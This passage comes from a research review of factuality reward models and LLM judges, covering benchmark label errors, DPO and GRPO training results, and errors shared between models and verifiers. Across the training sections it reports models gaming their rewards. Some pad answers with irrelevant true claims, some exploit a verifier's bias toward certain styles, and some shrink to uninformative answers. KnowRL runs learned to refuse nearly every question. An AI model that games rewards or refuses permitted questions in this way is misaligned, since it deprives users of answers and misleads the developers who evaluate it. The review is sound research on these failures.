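The researchers also inspected 30 failures by hand. These came from general chat and safety pairs in the benchmark RewardBench, which the fact-checking system was not built for, rather than from the long factual answers. In nine cases the system chose the wrong tool. For some harmful requests, for instance, it checked the facts and preferred the more accurate answer when it should have chosen the refusal. In 18 cases the judge was wrong both with and without tools, and six of those also involved the wrong tool.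 Overall accuracy on such pairs fell by less than two points, partly because the system used no tools on 73.9% of them.

These 100 pairs would suit a direct comparison with difference-only checking, but they might overstate its accuracy. Two answers sampled at a low temperature from one model tend to cover the same facts, so a changed date in one will often contradict the correct date in the other. The model's own errors are more likely to appear in both answers, and the labels do not account for any that the researchers missed.

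### Wrong and doubtful labels

Accuracy on a benchmark also depends on its labels. Land and Bikel looked for bad ones by giving about 21,000 test items to 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Normally, the stronger a model is, the more likely it is to agree with a correct label. They described this for each item with a curve:

$$P(\text{agree}) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty, a the steepness of the curve, c the rate of agreement for very weak models, and d the rate for very strong ones. They fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, agreement falls as models get stronger, and the label is suspect.

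| Test | Share of items with suspect labels |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, normal | 13% |
| RM-Bench chat, hard | 32% |
| JudgeBench knowledge | 14% |
| RewardBench 2 factuality | 10% |

GPT-5.4, after reading arguments from models on both sides, judged 81% of the suspect items across all the benchmarks to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. Not every suspect label is wrong, since the method also flagged six questions from a set that experts had validated, probably because strong models all chose the same plausible wrong option.

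The rate is high for the hard RM-Bench pairs because the concise version of the correct answer is often too short to be useful. For example, when the request is for an escargot recipe, the answer labelled better summarises the recipe in a sentence, while the one labelled worse gives ingredients, measurements and baking time. Every generative model that Land and Bikel tested preferred the full recipe. Across all their benchmarks, these models unanimously disagreed with the label on 27 items, 15 of which were hard RM-Bench chat pairs.

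Many of these labels may still be right for a factuality check, because the longer answer does contain a planted error. They are more troublesome for a reward, because a system that scores well on the hard pairs must sometimes prefer a useless sentence to a good recipe with a small mistake, and a developer may not want to train a policy on that preference. RewardAgent's 60.2% therefore shows that it is less influenced by style than ArmoRM is, but 100% would not be a sensible goal. In other pairs, the intended error is missing, and the two answers are equally accurate.

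Some JudgeBench labels are wrong because the answer keys to its exam questions contain mistakes. In a question about a hawk, for example, the correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the key gives 198.7. One response chose 198.7 and the other 202.7, so both are wrong, even though JudgeBench labels the first correct.

### Newer judges and reward models

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B are old models, so a gap between RewardAgent and an ordinary judge in early 2025 may no longer exist. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of factuality, with 475 questions from real users. Each question has four answers and only one is accurate, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Some of the errors occurred naturally, and others came from models instructed to make subtle mistakes.

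*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran two newer models on 300 of these questions. Its judges did not use search.

| Model | Type | Correct choice among four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 73.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 74.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6% |
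| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Judge | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge | 86.3% |

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the first two reward models picked the better answer in only 35.1% and 25.1% of the hard RM-Bench pairs, but here they found the one accurate answer among four about 74% of the time. They could evidently recognise many factual errors when style did not favour the wrong answer, so the hard RM-Bench scores reflect sensitivity to style more than knowledge.

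The newer Skywork model's high score should be read with some caution. Land and Bikel found that the model agreed with 78% of the suspect labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests. The training data is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which.

Huang and colleagues raised both judges' scores by running the same prompt on seven orderings of the answers, combining the scores and rankings, and averaging the results of three such rounds. GPT-5.4 rose to 91.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89.7%. Repeating the prompt with the answers in the same order brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from cancelling the effect of position. The three rounds took 21 calls per question, but a single round of seven raised GPT-5.4's score by 3.3 points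 and Claude's by 1.7. A tenth of the labels are in doubt, so a judge that was always right about the facts might not score much higher than 91%.

Scores on pairs seem to carry over to best-of-n. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with the results at 0.87, and factuality was the most predictive of its six parts. The correlation was weaker for PopQA, whose short factual questions are the most similar to TriviaQA's.

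Newer results on Peng and colleagues' benchmarks are harder to interpret. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists JudgeBench knowledge scores for several recent reward models that reason before giving a verdict. Many exceed RewardAgent's 68.2%, including RM-R1 at 76.0% and GRAM-R² at 90.9%. But in the same table GPT-4o scores 50.6%, whereas Peng and colleagues measured 64.6%, and a later version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 59.1%, whereas the original had scored 74.4%. These differences are nearly as large as RewardAgent's gain over ArmoRM, so comparing its score with one from another paper tells us little.

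Wang and colleagues also show that a judge can reach the right verdict for a poor reason. They trained judges to list their reasons before choosing an answer. When the training reward depended only on the verdict, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on matching human experts' reasons, that share fell almost to zero. Accuracy on the knowledge part of JudgeBench was also higher, at 73.4% instead of 65.6% for the larger of two models. Peng and colleagues measured only verdicts and did not report how often RewardAgent's list of differences contained the error that made one answer worse.

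Recent judges without search thus do well on this kind of test, and they may no longer have much of the weakness that RewardAgent was built to correct. No one appears to have published results for a difference check with a 2026 model, so it is unknown whether the check would still add anything. Evidence on search is equally limited. In trials on 50 questions, Huang and colleagues let evidence override the judge's choice and saw no reliable improvement, but they do not describe where the evidence came from. OpenReward, which does search, beat a reward model without search, but mostly on pairs that its own developers had made.

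RewardBench 2 is also poorly suited to measuring the benefit of search. Its developers labeled an answer accurate or inaccurate when two language models independently agreed. If both models missed an error because neither knew the fact, the false answer went into the benchmark as accurate, and a judge that found the truth online would lose a point for rejecting the answer. A better test would use questions about obscure subjects or recent events, with labels that people took from reliable documents.

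## What training on factual rewards does to a model

Training on a reward that usually picks the better of two answers does not always produce a better model. The direct evidence on difference-only checking comes from one experiment by Peng and colleagues. They trained Zephyr-7B with DPO twice, once on pairs labelled by RewardAgent and once on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, the preference-trained reward model inside RewardAgent.

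### RewardAgent's DPO results

The experiment used two sets of answers: the policy's own samples and UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of answers from several models with labels from GPT-4. RewardAgent ran on Llama 3 8B, probably with recalled evidence, since that is its default.

| Pairs labelled by | Answers written by | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no DPO) | | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
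| ArmoRM | The policy | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| RewardAgent | The policy | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4 | Several models | 54.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| ArmoRM | Several models | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| RewardAgent | Several models | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 |

When the policy was trained with DPO on its own samples, RewardAgent's labels led to higher scores than ArmoRM's, by 3.7 points on TriviaQA and 4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. But RewardAgent's labels raised the TriviaQA score by only half a point over the model before DPO, so most of the TriviaQA gap is there because training on ArmoRM's labels lowered the score. TriviaQA requires an exact match, so a model that had learned to write longer answers could lose points without forgetting anything.

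The gain on TruthfulQA is larger, at 9.0 points over the model before DPO, although ArmoRM's labels alone gave a gain of 4.9 points. When the answers came from several models, ArmoRM's labels did slightly better than RewardAgent's. Peng and colleagues used the version of the test in which the model writes its own answer. The usual software scores these answers by word overlap with lists of true and false answers, so wording can also affect the score.

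RewardAgent's reward also included the check for length and format. With the policy's own samples, training on RewardAgent's reward gave scores 5.5 points higher than ArmoRM on IFEval and 7.6 points higher on CELLO, the two tests of instruction following. Peng and colleagues did not train a model on the factuality check alone, so their results do not show how much of any gain came from checking facts. They also did not count false claims in long answers, where skipping shared claims should save the most work.

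### Binary RAR

Chen and colleagues' Binary RAR reward checks each answer as a whole, without comparing it to another. It is the main alternative to difference-only checking because it also avoids looking up every claim separately. A keyword search picks eight passages from the web pages stored for the prompt. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, then reads the prompt, the answer and the passages in one pass. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Under the verifier's instructions, omissions don't count as errors.

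They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on factual prompts from real conversations, with eight answers per prompt. The long-form figures below give the average share of claims that the evidence did not support, in biographies and in answers about other, often obscure, subjects. The short-form figures give the share of short questions answered incorrectly. AlpacaEval measures chat quality, adjusted for length.

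| Training of Qwen3-8B | Long-form errors | Short-form errors | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore's labels | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO with a general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO with Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced long-form errors slightly more than VeriScore did, with almost no loss of chat quality. The comparison is slightly uneven because Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit damage to other abilities, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000. Training with the general quality judge made long answers less accurate, which supports the earlier concern about preference rewards.

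The model improved mainly by getting better at withholding doubtful claims. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, with incorrect claims falling from 21.2 to 5.0 and correct claims barely changing, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA's short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did attempt rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training, so it had not learned more facts.

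The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β helps to explain this. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β). Because r is only 0 or 1, every answer without a detected error gets the same multiplier. The best policy therefore keeps the relative odds of these answers and makes all the others much rarer.

Rewarding error-free answers favours short ones, even though length is not part of the reward. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being correct, an answer with five claims is free of errors 59% of the time, and one with twenty claims 12% of the time. If the reference model writes the two lengths equally often, 83% of its error-free answers are short, and the ideal policy would produce short answers at that same rate.

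Chen and colleagues saw this when the penalty was weak. With β at 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 fixed the problem. They report using 0.001 for the 8B model in their main experiments, so the failed test may have used the smaller model. In theory both values are low enough to permit nearly the same ideal policy, so the stronger penalty probably helped by slowing the drift towards it. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

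Besides the share of uncontradicted claims, which the policy exploited by making less relevant statements, they tried two other rewards. The first converted VeriScore to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5, but it was still sensitive to style. The second had the same verifier rate each answer from 0 to 10, and the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. RewardAgent's verifier also rates whole answers on a numerical scale, so a policy might exploit it in the same way, although no one appears to have tested this.

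### An attempt to reproduce five other methods

Chen and colleagues' results come from their own experiments, and other published gains in factuality have been hard to repeat. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported the first independent reproduction of five training methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH, and the three-term reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce the results of any of them.

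- FLAME improved factual accuracy on biographies by 2.6 points over standard training, against a published 5.6. Its answers won 37.7% of comparisons for helpfulness with the standard model's, against a published 51.2%.
- FactAlign's released model did beat its starting point, but a model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves, without part of the original data, got worse.
- FactGRPO's precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, after about a tenth of the published training.
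- FAITH produced about a quarter of the published gain for the version without its retrieval step.

KnowRL shows how a factual reward can teach a model to refuse. A correct answer earns 2 points, an incorrect one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds. Four training runs ended with the model refusing nearly every question. A fifth, which used the paper's learning rate and initial supervised stage, did not.

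After training, the released KnowRL model correctly answered two of 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, down from nine before training. Its score still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, because the score leaves out questions the model declines, and the share it declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%.

Amatya and colleagues then used all five methods to train Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting models on the same two sets of short questions and two sets of long-form prompts. Only two results beat the original model by a statistically significant margin, both on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH had higher precision because its biographies averaged only about three words. FactGRPO's F1 score rose by 0.017, but this gain was not significant under a slightly different setting for recall. On TruthfulQA, the original model scored 41.6%, FactGRPO 23.1% and FAITH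 17.0%.

FactGRPO's reward also gave credit for true claims that did not answer the prompt. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, a model trained without the relevance part of the reward said it did not know him, then explained what garden designers do. The factual part of the reward, which is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, was 0.93. Fourteen true claims and no false ones would give that score, while an honest refusal with no claims would get 0. The relevance part can add at most 0.1, so including it would not remove the incentive to add irrelevant true claims.

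It is less clear that the reward caused the padding. Irrelevant supported claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range across all the methods that wrote long answers. With so little training, the model may not have learned to exploit the reward much further.

The study has other limits. It trained one 8B model, once per method, through small adapters (added weights that leave the rest of the model fixed), and with smaller budgets than the original papers. Longer training of the full model could give larger gains. Reinforcement learning did no better on this benchmark than training on fixed preference data, whereas Chen and colleagues found a large difference. The five methods did not include Binary RAR or RewardAgent, and no reward in the study checked only the differences between answers. The results are a reason to doubt gains that have not been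 reproduced, including RewardAgent's, but they are not evidence against difference-only checking.

### What a difference check would teach

Peng and colleagues used only DPO, so we have to infer how difference-only rewards affect a model in reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy often writes about the Harrow Bridge, which opened in 1921. Some answers give the right year, some give 1912, and some give no year. Assume the evidence always shows which year is correct.

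The table shows how far the reward for each kind of answer is above or below the group average, which is what GRPO uses. When only contradictions count, an answer's reward is its average result against the group, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if there is no dispute. When one-sided claims count too, a correct year scores 1, a wrong year scores −1 and no year scores 0. The columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column matter.

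| Group of answers | Contradictions only | One-sided claims too | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Some are right** | | | |
| 1921 (20%) | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| 1912 (60%) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| No year (20%) | 0 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| **None are right** | | | |
| 1912 (80%) | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| No year (20%) | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

When some answers give the right year, a check for contradictions works well because it favours that year and does not directly encourage leaving the year out. Binary RAR, by contrast, rewards an answer that omits the year as much as a correct one. When no answer gives the right year, the check for contradictions provides no training signal, because an answer without a year does not contradict one that says 1912. Binary RAR still trains the policy to leave the year out in that case.

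Binary RAR's measured gains came largely from omissions and refusals, so a reward based only on contradictions between answers would probably not reduce false claims as much. Also checking claims that appear in only one answer should teach the model to leave out false claims, while still favouring an answer that gives the right year over one that gives no year, but it requires many more searches.

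A contradiction check scores a vague answer the same as one that omits the fact. "The early twentieth century" leaves nothing to dispute, so it neither gains nor loses reward, and how common such answers become depends on the policy's other incentives. If developers compare the policy's answers with those of a more accurate model, vagueness becomes the safer choice, because the policy's specific claims will be judged wrong more often than right when the two disagree. Chen and colleagues observed a drift towards broad, trivially true statements in a model trained on VeriScore, but it remains a prediction for difference-only checking.

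If every answer wrongly gives 1912, none of the three rewards penalises the error, because it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. Full fact-checking with an additive score would not penalise the error either, but the developer would at least learn of it and could then add a correct answer from another source.

### How often answers share an error

No one appears to have measured shared errors in the training pairs used for RewardAgent. Several studies have measured them in other settings, mostly with short answers or multiple-choice questions.

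Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 graduate students drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 models. In 77% of the full GPT-4.1 model's runs on difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of the samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement runs. For 28% of the questions, every student who tried the question with this model got a confidently wrong result.

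If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its samples, two samples will both contain that error 81% of the time, and all eight samples in a group will contain it 43% of the time. In the other groups, the samples that disagree may be wrong in a different way.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Claude Opus 4.7, which answered each of 48 questions ten times. At least 80% of the answers agreed on 88% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those questions.

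These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary prose. With only four options, wrong answers can easily coincide, and some of the agreement came from a habit of favoring certain positions in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority choice remained the same answer for only 56% of the questions. A few answer keys also looked doubtful.

Using answers from different models helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more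 similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

This can be true even though Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors. A second model often avoids the first one's error, but when it is also wrong, it tends to make the same error. The 9.6% figure includes questions that Llama answered correctly, and an error counts as repeated only if the same wrong answer appeared in every sample. The questions also had no fixed answer options.

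### Errors shared with the verifier

The same problem arises when a verifier relies on recalled evidence. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever they matched its own. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company or family.

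Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. On average, two models both accepted about 13% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. The share of false claims that two judges accept depends on their separate error rates on those claims, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

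$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate verifier therefore helps more than a less correlated one.

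Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read truth judgements from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Tan and colleagues' results are more encouraging about using a second model, at least a large one. They trained a classifier on the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B to detect that model's self-consistent errors, and it scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B raised the score to 0.88. Using a 3-billion-parameter Llama instead raised it to 0.85.

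Disputes, in which a verifier must choose between two conflicting claims, remove some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the text answers came from pairs in which both models accepted both statements. A verifier in a dispute cannot accept both. In the remaining shared errors, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. A verifier that does this in a dispute rewards the wrong answer. Applying these results to disputed dates is an inference, but they suggest that showing a verifier both claims is safer than asking about each one alone.

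### When answers become more alike

As a policy settles on one version of a fact, its samples differ on that fact less often. If 50% of its answers say 1921 and the rest say 1912, half of all pairs differ on the year. The table shows how quickly these differences disappear as one version becomes more common.

| Share giving the more common year | Pairs with a dispute | Groups of eight with a dispute |
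|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 18% | 57% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% |

The figures are the same whether the more common year is right or wrong. If it is right, the policy has little left to learn, but if it is wrong, the more often the policy makes that error, the fewer chances the check has to correct it.

False disputes also matter more as real ones become rarer. Suppose that in 5% of pairs, the model that lists the differences reports a dispute that does not exist. These errors matter little when half of all pairs contain a real dispute, but when only 2% do, false disputes outnumber real ones by more than two to one.

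Pairs of answers with no factual dispute still affect training. RewardAgent adds the factual score to ArmoRM's score, so one answer will usually score higher, and DPO will treat it as the better one and learn mostly from differences in style.

Yamamoto and Kawahara measured the harm from such pairs in their work on teaching a model new material. In about two thirds of their pairs, the rejected answer agreed with the reference answer on the facts. Ordinary DPO on these pairs did not improve accuracy. Accuracy did improve when they reversed the preference in the pairs that differed only in style. If p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets the weight

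$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With two factual pairs and three that differ only in style, each style-only pair is reversed and given a weight w of 2/3. The factual pairs push the model towards the style of the chosen answers with a total weight of 2, and the reversed pairs push it back with 3 × 2/3 = 2. Discarding the style-only pairs instead would leave nothing to offset the style differences in the factual pairs.

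The calculation assumes that the difference in style is roughly the same in every pair. That is reasonable here because all the chosen answers came from one source and all the rejected ones from another. In RewardAgent's on-policy data, both answers come from the same policy and the style difference varies from pair to pair, so the method might not transfer. A simpler option is to keep only pairs where the evidence settled a factual disagreement and the two answers have similar length and format.

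Peng and colleagues collected their pairs once, before training, so their experiment could not show whether disputes became rarer as the policy changed. To find out, a developer could draw new samples at intervals during training and count both the disputes the check finds and the false claims a full fact-check finds in the same answers. If disputes fell much faster than false claims, the policy would be repeating the same errors across its answers instead of correcting them.
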